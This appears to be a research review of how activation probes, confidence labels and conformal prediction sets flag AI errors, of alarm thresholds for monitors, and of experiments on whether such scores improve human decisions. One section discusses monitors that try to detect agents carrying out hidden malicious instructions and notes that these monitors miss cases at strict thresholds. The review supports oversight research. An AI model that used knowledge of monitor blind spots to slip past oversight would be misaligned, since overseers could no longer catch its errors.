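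A probe that performs worse than the model's own confidence could still be useful if it catches errors that other signals miss. To test this, Li and colleagues first trained a predictor on everything they could observe without activations, including the question, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement across repeated samples. They then measured how much adding activations improved the predictor, using two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

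In one task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. Activations raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for the other. There was little left to gain, since the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for one model. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. The larger gain fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues also gave the predictor the model's full response.

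So activations did contain extra information, but much less than a probe's performance alone would suggest. Li and colleagues had also trained the baseline predictor on answers marked right or wrong, so it was partly an outside score, not just the model's own confidence.

### What a probe may be detecting

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Activations improved predictions of whether an answer was right by at most about three percentage points over the best prediction from information about the question. That information included the type of question, which mattered a great deal, since the models answered 62% of one type correctly and 20% of another. Activations were more informative about whether a model would refuse to answer. The paper suggests this is because refusing is the model's own decision, so its activations must contain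 it, while whether an answer is right also depends on facts about the world that the model need not represent.

If a model has learned a wrong birth year from a mistake repeated across many websites, its activations may look the same as they do for a birth year it has learned correctly. But they can reflect how familiar the model is with the person, and low familiarity predicts errors on average because models make more mistakes about obscure people.

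A probe can do well by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this by also comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty can't help. Once the researchers accounted for difficulty, activations from early in the model's reasoning added little across different questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Such a probe might help an overseer choose between two drafts of an answer. It would be less useful for deciding which questions to review if she already knew which ones were hard.

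### Probes against stated certainty

Probes look better when compared with the certainty a model states in words. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on other subjects, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the probes with stated certainty and with a predictor that used only the text of the question. The table shows how much each probe's AUROC exceeded that of the better alternative, with the range across models.

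| Questions | Advantage of the probe |
|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.28 to 0.39 |

On maths word problems, however, neither the probes nor the alternatives predicted well which answers would be right. On new trivia questions, the predictor that saw only the question did slightly better than the probe. It had apparently learned which kinds of trivia were hard, but that helped little on other subjects.

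In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) placed the probe at the exact words of the answer, such as "Ulm" in a longer sentence, and detected errors better than existing methods did. But they found a similar limit, since a probe trained on one task worked on another only if both required similar skills. Li and colleagues add that, on new datasets, these probes had only a limited advantage over a baseline that used output probabilities.

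These results suggest that a probe is worth having when the alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. A probe is not reliably better than the model's internal probabilities, so when those are available, it makes sense for a developer to start with them and check how much a probe adds. Roy and colleagues recommend using both but did not test the combination. Before the model starts to answer, there are no answer probabilities to use instead, but the probe was also weak at that point, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

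### Models that answer without knowing

Stated certainty may be unreliable partly because of how developers test and train models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, explains that tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage models to attempt every question. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

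The company's own test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and subtracts points for wrong answers. It also measures a guessing rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

The rates varied widely in the test's first year. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 64% for xAI's Grok 4. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra. The next month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2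 Astra.

The guessing rate is the share of questions a model doesn't get right on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 58 of 100 questions correctly, which matches Gemini 4 Carbon's actual score. On the other 42 questions, a model with a guessing rate of 11% gives about 5 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 59% gives about 25. The first model is therefore right 93% of the time when it answers, compared with 70% for the second. An overseer can take some reassurance from the fact that the first model answered at all, but much less from the second.

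These rates measure what models write, so they don't show that internal probabilities are equally poor. A model that guesses may still assign its guess a low probability. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models answered "I don't know" mostly on questions with low probe scores, so the activations contained information related to the decision to decline. An outside score is more useful when a model often guesses, because there are more errors to catch, and when the overseer can see only the text.

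### From a score to an alarm

An overseer needs a threshold to act on a score. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 outputs, 100 (1%) of which are bad. At the chosen threshold, it catches 90% of the bad outputs and also flags 5% of the good ones. That makes 90 real alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so about 15% of the 585 alarms are real.

| Bad outputs | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
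|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 43% | 1% | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

How good a monitor looks depends on how common bad outputs are. The third row uses the figures for McKenzie and colleagues' best probe at a strict threshold. Fewer of that probe's alarms are false, but it misses 57 of the 100 bad outputs.

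Even the monitor in the second row is useful. It flags 585 of 10,000 outputs, and only about one in 940 of the other 9,415 is bad. But if each review takes five minutes, checking the flagged outputs takes 49 hours, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 85% of them may stop looking carefully.

A second monitor could screen the 585 alarms first. If it also caught 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones, 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones would remain. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the same harmless texts trigger both, many more false alarms will remain.

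### Why a high AUROC is not enough

An alarm uses a single threshold, so a monitor can perform badly there despite a high AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. Suppose a monitor scores 100 good outputs and 10 bad ones for suspicion. Eight of the good outputs score higher than all the bad ones, and the other 92 score lower, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the overseer can accept false alarms on only 5% of the good outputs, the threshold must be above some of those eight, and therefore above every bad output, so the monitor misses all 10 bad outputs.

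In an audit of monitors for AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether probes could predict when an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once.

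Gao also tested monitors on McKenzie and colleagues' task of spotting high-stakes conversations, again with a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms.

| Monitor | AUROC | High-stakes conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the text only | 0.940 | 38% |
| Probe only | 0.945 | 50% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64% |

The AUROCs are nearly the same, but the combined monitor caught far more than the one that used only words, so comparing AUROCs would have hidden most of the probe's value. The thresholds turned out stricter than necessary, with false alarms on less than 1% of the low-stakes conversations in all three rows, and looser thresholds would have caught more.

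Other thresholds were too loose. In the test with hidden instructions, two monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, but their false alarm rates on new cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. The new cases evidently differed from those Gao had used to set the thresholds, as happened with the hospital's new scanner in the previous section.

Setting a strict threshold also takes more data than building a conformal set. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* safe cases. The false alarm rate will exceed 5% only if none of those cases came from the top 5% of scores for safe outputs. The chance of that is 0.95^*m*, which first falls below 5% at *m* = 59, so the developer needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that this particular threshold keeps false alarms to 5% or less. A conformal set with a 5% error rate needs only 19 cases because its guarantee is an average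 over many possible calibration sets.

Gao set no threshold for an agent that works through websites, because the 23 independent groups of safe cases were too few even for a 10% limit. Software that reported the result automatically would have shown a false-alarm rate of zero, because a monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can be much higher per task than per step. If a monitor checks an agent at ten steps of a harmless task and has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, assuming the steps are independent. An overseer who has to investigate every task with an alarm would then investigate about two in five harmless tasks, even though the monitor's specified rate is 5%.

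## Do trust scores shown to people make their decisions more accurate?

A score can separate right outputs from wrong ones without improving decisions. For decisions to improve, the overseer has to follow the AI more when the score is high than when it is low, and combine the score sensibly with what she already knows about the case. Researchers have shown people confidence labels, percentages and conformal sets to test whether they do this.

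### Labels that match the answer and labels that don't

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers simulated the AI and scripted half of its answers to be right. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

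The researchers scripted the confidence labels too. On eight puzzles the labels matched the answers, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and on the remaining five they were always medium. People's accuracy rose from their first to their final answers by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points on those with mismatched labels (0 to 4).

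The 20-point gain can't all be attributed to the labels. The AI was right much more often than the participants, so its answers would probably have helped without labels, but no group saw the answers without them. The 18-point difference between the two kinds of puzzle is a better estimate of the labels' effect, but it is also uncertain. Everyone got the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, and people may have found it easier to recognise good advice on some puzzles than on others.

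Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels calibrated and the mismatched ones miscalibrated, but the two sets differ mainly in discrimination, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The matching labels do this perfectly, while the mismatched labels rank wrong answers above right ones. Participants saw both kinds mixed together and could not tell which was which. Someone who accepted every high-confidence answer and rejected every low-confidence one would have judged the AI correctly on eight of the 15 puzzles, barely better than chance.

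People still followed the confidence labels. On the researchers' odds-based measures, they were about three times as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the AI's wrong answer was labeled high-confidence instead of low. They were more than eleven times as likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI's right answer was labeled low-confidence instead of high. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label matched the answer's correctness made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 compared with 2.09).

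### Correcting a score from experience

If a score separates right answers from wrong ones well but its numbers are too high or too low, an overseer might learn to correct it in her head, much as a developer could relabel Score B in the earlier example. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, people watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI claimed had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if their judgement was correct.

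The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence separated right claims from wrong ones so well that an ideal user could have judged 97% of them correctly. Each person saw one of four versions of the confidence:

| Confidence | Accuracy in first ten rounds | Accuracy in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
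| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with inflated or deflated confidence as with the standard version. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Of the people shown it, 44% were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

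So poor calibration may do little lasting damage if the score discriminates well and people soon learn the right answers. But a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and for some outputs nobody ever finds out. Her own impression of each scan also makes it harder to see how the score alone relates to the truth. And experience can't help people use labels like those in the puzzle experiment, because no consistent correction would make the labels reliable.

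### Conformal sets against lists of three

A conformal set is longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first preregistered randomised trials of whether this helps people. In its three tasks, participants named everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or classified a highlighted name in a sentence, for example as a company or an athlete.

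The experiment had 450 people in nine groups. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Each person judged 50 cases, or 100 in the photograph task, and saw the right answer after each one. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the three-answer lists contained the right answer and used that rate as the target for the conformal sets. The lists and sets therefore contained the right answer about equally often, but the sets varied in length.

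People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate on all three tasks than both people given three-answer lists and people without help. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given lists. The table gives the gains as standardised effects, the same units as Haag's average for explanations.

| Task | Average set length | Gain over no help | Gain over three-answer lists | Accuracy of the model alone |
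|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

These effects are far larger than Haag's 0.09 for adding an explanation to the AI's answer, but they can't be compared directly because no group in this trial saw the model's single best answer alone. Part of the sets' benefit may come from that answer.

The results by set length make this likely. Compared with both lists and no help, the sets helped most when they contained only one answer. People with three-answer lists always saw three options, with no indication of which the model rated most likely, even when it gave one answer nearly all the probability. In a follow-up with 50 new people, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method on the emotion task. The average set length rose from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.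 People did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but there were fewer one-answer sets.

When a set had several answers, people often picked the wrong one. The emotion sets contained the right answer 91.8% of the time, so at least 33 of every 41 mistakes happened with the right answer in the set. The screen also showed "a 92% probability the answer is one of" the suggestions, which encouraged people to apply the average coverage to each individual set.

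People with sets were more accurate than the model alone only on the photographs. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people with sets. The result on photographs is weak evidence that the sets helped, because people without help also beat the model there. As in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, people with sets did best where people were already good at the task.

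### Long sets and unfamiliar images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 599 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no AI. The second saw the model's top answer with its probability, the third saw its ten most likely answers with their probabilities, and the fourth saw a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%. People could also search for labels the AI had not suggested.

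The researchers altered 12 of each person's 16 images by blurring them or adding artificial snow or frost, to imitate cases unlike the model's training data. They also chose equal numbers of easy and hard images, counting an image as hard if the model gave the right label a low probability.

Overall, people were right 41% of the time without AI, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with a conformal set. Seeing the AI's suggestions helped a great deal, and it mattered little in which form. But the averages hide large differences between kinds of images:

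| Images | Top answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, shorter sets (about 8 labels) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets (about 30 labels) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets (about 91 labels) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy altered images, the top answer was always right, and all three displays included it. People with conformal sets still did ten points worse than people who saw only the top answer. The sets gave them wrong labels to choose from as well, without probabilities that might have helped them pick the right one.

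On the hard altered images, the model's top answer was wrong 19 times out of 20, while the conformal sets contained the right label nine times out of ten. The sets helped on these images even when they were very long. But on the images in the last row, people without AI scored 52.2%, about the same as people with sets. People who saw the top answer scored 11 points lower than those without AI, and people who saw ten answers scored 22 points lower. The probabilities shown next to these answers did not prevent the drop in accuracy, because the model's confidence was unreliable on such images.

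The conditions also favoured conformal sets, because coverage stayed high even though alterations like these break the coverage guarantee. Jessica Hullman, one of the experiment's authors, writes in a blog post that coverage was a little above 80% across all the altered images and about 95% on the ones people saw. Sets that missed the right label more often would presumably have helped less.

Participants overvalued every display. When asked how much they would pay to use theirs again, they offered $1.70 to $1.84 on average, although the displays had raised their earnings by $0.86 to $0.98. People with conformal sets had gained the most but did not offer more than the others.

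The results of the two experiments are consistent if short lists are what help people. The sets averaged about two answers and often contained just one when there were 10 or 20 possible answers, but a hard image could produce a set of 90 when there were 1,000 possible labels. The experiments also compared conformal sets with different alternatives. The sets clearly beat unordered lists of three, but their overall advantage over a single answer with a probability was only three points. An organisation that already shows the model's confidence should therefore expect a smaller benefit from conformal sets than the first trial suggests.

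### Sets that help some groups more than others

Sets that help on average may not help equally with decisions about different people. In the 2024 trial, people did worse with the sets than without help when naming a few kinds of objects that the model often got wrong, such as buckets and blankets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) then studied how the effects of sets differ across groups of people in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*.

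The study recruited 600 participants for three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in an actor's voice. For each task, 50 people had no help and three groups of 50 saw sets of possible answers. Each group's sets were built in a different way, but all were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

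Ordinary conformal sets use one threshold for everyone. Setting a separate threshold for each group, as with the plant species described earlier, makes coverage roughly equal across groups. Researchers had widely accepted equal coverage as a standard of fairness. The table shows how each method changed the odds of a right answer compared with no help.

| Person being judged | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
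|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: middle-aged | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unclear | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices: women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices: men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

An odds ratio of 1.34 would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%, and one of 0.91 would lower it to about 58%. With ordinary sets, participants improved more on photographs of younger people than on those of older people. Equalising coverage widened the gap in accuracy gains between the most-helped and least-helped age groups from 3.23 to 6.25 percentage points. The gap between men and women also widened in the other two tasks, including the voice task, where there had been almost no gap before.

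The cause seems to be the length of the sets. If a model is less accurate on photographs of older people, the only way to raise their coverage is to add answers to their sets. The sets for younger people can shrink, because their coverage was above the target. In the photograph task, equalising coverage cut the largest difference in coverage between groups from 11.4 points to 2.6, but it raised the largest difference in average set length from 0.75 answers to 3.16, and people make better use of short sets.

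The figures for individual groups are imprecise. For example, the apparent harm to older people and those of unclear age was not statistically significant, although the gap widened in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set length, or the frequency of one-answer sets, instead of coverage. But the sets would then omit the right answer more often for the groups that are harder for the model. A doctor who relies on the set to remind her of rare diseases might reasonably prefer the longer list.

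### When the AI's evidence is not new

A probability can also fail to help when the person already has most of the information behind it. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and thinks there is a 70% chance of pneumonia, and an AI also gives 70%. If the chance was 50% before any evidence and the two judgments rest on separate evidence, she should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives a probability of 84%. But if the AI's figure comes from the same shadow, she should stay at 70% because it adds no new information. Treating shared evidence as if it were separate is called correlation neglect.

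*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this among 227 professional radiologists assessing chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some cases with an AI's probability for each possible disease and some without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with the combined judgment of five experienced specialists.

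The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average, while showing them the clinical history did. The radiologists did use the AI's probabilities, since their own estimates moved towards them. Seeing the probabilities improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the accuracy of those who were already confident.

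Someone who combined all the evidence correctly would never expect more evidence to make their decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained the pattern. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its evidence as independent of theirs. Giving the AI too little weight would, on its own, only have reduced the benefit of using it. But treating its evidence as independent can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without AI.

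Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a person answers a yes-or-no question by adding up many small clues, each a positive or negative number. The person answers yes if the total is above zero and no if it is below.

Suppose each clue moves a reviewer's total by an average of 0.01 in the right direction, with a variance of 0.02. With 100 clues, her total has an average of 1 in the right direction and a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The chance that the total falls on the right side of zero depends on the average divided by the standard deviation, which is 1/1.41 = 0.71. If the total follows a bell curve, she is right 76.0% of the time.

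The AI has 40 clues, which make it right 67.3% of the time by itself. But 36 of the 40 are clues that the reviewer also has. If she neglects this and simply adds the AI's total to her own, the sum has an average of 1.4. Its variance has two parts:

- 68 clues count once, 64 of them hers alone and 4 the AI's alone. They contribute 68 × 0.02 = 1.36.
- 36 clues count twice. Doubling a number multiplies its variance by four, so they contribute 36 × 4 × 0.02 = 2.88.

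The total variance is 4.24 and the standard deviation is 2.06. The ratio falls to 1.4/2.06 = 0.68, and she is right 75.2% of the time, slightly less often than without the AI. The noise from counting the shared clues twice reduces her accuracy more than the four new clues improve it.

| How the reviewer decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uses only her own clues | 76.0% |
| Adds the AI's total to hers, with 36 of its 40 clues shared | 75.2% |
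| Gives the AI's total a quarter of the weight of hers, with the same overlap | 76.1% |
| Weights the two totals in the best possible way, with the same overlap | 76.1% |
| Adds the AI's total to hers, with no clues shared | 79.9% |

The reviewer loses less than a point from double-counting. Overlap hurts her more by removing most of the possible benefit. She would gain almost four points from the same AI if they shared no clues, but with 36 shared clues she gains only about 0.1, even with perfect weighting. Distrusting the AI protects her here, since giving it a quarter of the weight is nearly ideal. If nine-tenths of the AI's clues were still shared, it would need 80 clues before she could add its total to hers without doing worse.

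*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result for numerical estimates. It also separates the loss of new information from the harm of double-counting, and both disappear when the evidence doesn't overlap.

Kong and colleagues applied their model to 2,199 multiple-choice answers in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People had first answered alone, then again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model from Meta. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. People who saw GPT-4o's responses reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. People who saw Llama's responses were about as accurate as Llama alone.

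In this data, people's main mistake was trusting the AI too little, giving it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The results ruled out the possibility that people completely ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. That overlap was also small, so there was little evidence to count twice. People already had an estimated 7% of the AI's evidence for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller model. The estimate was about 20% in maths and close to zero in moral reasoning. Overlap is probably larger in radiology, where the person and the AI look at the same image.

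An outside score can also overlap with what the reviewer already knows. In the 2024 trial of conformal sets, people without help also did worse on the cases where the model produced long sets, so the length of a set partly reflected difficulty they might have noticed themselves. A radiologist can already see the blur if a neighbour score is low because the scan is blurred, but she learns something new if it is low because the AI failed on similar scans at another hospital. Kong and colleagues recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack, and a developer could use the same principle to choose what goes into a score.

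## Which does better when both are tested on the same task?

Experiments on explanations and on scores usually differ in their tasks, participants and comparison groups, so comparing their results can't show which works better. A few studies have tested both on the same cases, but the score was nearly always the model's own confidence rather than an outside score. Their planned tests of accuracy found no significant difference between explanations and confidence.

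### Confidence against explanations

Later studies build on two experiments. In the first, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts from the 1994 US census such as age, education and occupation. In each of 40 cases, people answered first, then received information from an AI, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, expressed as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. This number was the model's own probability, which the researchers had checked for calibration, not an outside score.

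People who didn't see the AI's confidence followed it about equally often whether it was sure or unsure. Those who saw the confidence followed the AI much more when it was above 80%. This was true even for people who had to decide whether to rely on the AI without seeing its answer.

But their final answers were not significantly more accurate. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. When the AI was confident, people had usually given the same answer already, so trusting it more changed few decisions. When it was unsure, the cases were hard for people too, and their own answers were no better than the AI's. As in the worked example with 100 cases, a signal that makes an overseer doubt the outputs that deserve doubt helps only if she does better than the AI on those cases. Some participants also knew the person's marital status, a relevant fact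 that the AI lacked, but this made no significant difference to how much they trusted the AI.

Zhang and colleagues then recruited nine more people, who saw a bar chart of each fact's contribution to the prediction instead of the AI's confidence. They could have estimated the confidence by adding up the bars by eye, because the bars for and against nearly balance when the model is unsure. But they followed the AI about equally often at every level of confidence, as did people who saw only the prediction. Their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower than that of the other groups, but the difference was not significant.

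This experiment is good evidence that confidence affects trust, but weak evidence about accuracy. The comparison with explanations used three groups of nine people, and the group that saw explanations was recruited separately rather than randomly assigned. With 360 decisions per group, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Explanations on top of confidence

The second experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, was much larger. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had noticed that studies reporting benefits from explanations used AIs that were better than people at the task, and that would have done better alone than with a person. On the income task, for instance, they put the pair's accuracy at 73% and the AI's at 75%. They therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

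Of the 1,626 people recruited for three tasks, about 100 per condition remained after screening. In two of the tasks, people judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words in the reviews or written reasons for the answers to the law questions. No group saw explanations without confidence, so the experiment tested whether explanations help when people already see the AI's confidence.

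On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer reached 88%. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than showing them the AI's answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

These results are precise enough to rule out a large benefit. For the beer reviews, the estimated effect of adding highlights ranges from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of about half a point. Haag's average effect for explanations would be roughly half a point here, so the two findings are compatible.

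On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those would offset a loss of about five points on the other eight. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on it less.

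They also tried using confidence to decide what to explain. People saw highlights for only the AI's answer when its confidence was in the upper half, and for both answers when it was in the lower half. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews fell in the lower half, so confidence alone had already narrowed down where most of the errors were. People agreed with the AI less often on those lower-confidence reviews. But the AI was still right on 18 of the 25, so doubting it in general could lose as many correct answers as it gained, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

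Poor explanations don't seem to be the reason, because a researcher's hand-picked highlights did no better than automatic ones. A lack of feedback doesn't seem to be the reason either. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis links it to worse results with explanations, but these participants saw the right answer after every case. Participants did like the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with the hand-picked highlights, compared with 57% with confidence alone.

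### Understanding the model without catching its errors

Explanations may help people understand the model even if they don't make decisions more accurate. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) tested this with 112 people, using a version of the income task with the threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. Each person judged 16 cases, and the AI was right on 75% of them.

The first of the four groups saw only the AI's prediction, and the second also saw its confidence. The third saw both, along with how often the AI was right for each answer, which was 91% of the time when it predicted a lower income but only 59% when it predicted a higher one. The fourth saw all of this plus charts of which facts mattered for the current prediction and for the model in general.

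Every group that saw confidence ended up significantly more accurate than the AI alone, but the group that saw only predictions did not. Adding the track record or explanations brought no further improvement. The groups are hard to compare, though, because the two with the most information were already more accurate before they got any help. One possible reason is that the explanation group had to pass a quiz on reading the charts, which may have removed some weaker participants.

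Explanations clearly helped people answer questions about the model. When asked which fact had mattered most in a particular prediction, 64% of the people who had seen explanations answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. They were also better at predicting the model's answers and at picking changes that would alter them. But when people had to judge whether a given prediction was right, as an overseer must, the groups did not differ significantly. When both the person and the AI were confident, accuracy fell significantly only in the group with explanations.

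The track record is the closest thing to an outside score in this study, since it came from cases with known answers. It had only two values, one for each possible answer, so it couldn't distinguish between two cases with the same prediction. People still seem to have used it. When people were unsure and disagreed with a confident AI, those shown the track record switched to a prediction of lower income 89% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only confidence. When the AI predicted higher income, the figures were 41% and 57%. These percentages come from few decisions, and Papantonis and Belle treat them as a pattern to investigate.

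### When people prefer counterfactuals

A Georgia Tech study appears to favour explanations, but on the basis of a questionnaire. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and behaviour. A virtual robot suggested answers and was wrong five times. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw one of seven displays: a counterfactual, a decision tree, similar cases, a score for each feature's relevance, a sentence about the most relevant feature, the probability of each answer, or the share of experts who had supposedly chosen each answer.

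The eight groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time taken or the number of suggestions they accepted. They did differ in how they rated the displays on 30 statements, such as whether they understood how the robot had reached its answer. Total ratings could range from 30 to 210. Counterfactuals averaged 177, no explanation 158 and probabilities 145.

Probabilities were almost certain to score badly on this measure, because a figure of 80% doesn't explain how a model reached its answer. It could still be an excellent guide to whether the answer is right. Participants who gave higher ratings tended to be more accurate, but the correlation across all participants was only 0.15, so the ratings explain about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

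Silva and colleagues made up the experts' votes, along with the other displays, and designed every display to support the robot's suggestion even when it was wrong. So the votes weren't a real outside score, though they seemed to come from people independent of the robot. Real experts would sometimes have voted against the robot, and those disagreements would make their votes useful to an overseer.

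### Loans and job candidates

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared more kinds of explanation on a single task. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all of that plus one kind of explanation each: similar applications, feature weights, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

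Feature weights, the kind of explanation the researchers had expected to work best, showed no significant advantage in the planned test. The paper's abstract reports that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but in the main analysis that result also missed the significance threshold, which was strict because the researchers were testing several hypotheses. It met the threshold only in a later, unplanned analysis that separated cases by whether the AI was right. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights.

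The loan study can't show whether seeing the AI's confidence helps, because everyone who had an AI saw its confidence, and that confidence was misleading on the chosen cases. The AI was right on two of the four applications where it had high confidence and on three of the four where it had low confidence. People still followed the confidence levels, as they did the mismatched labels in the puzzle experiment. The odds that they agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low.

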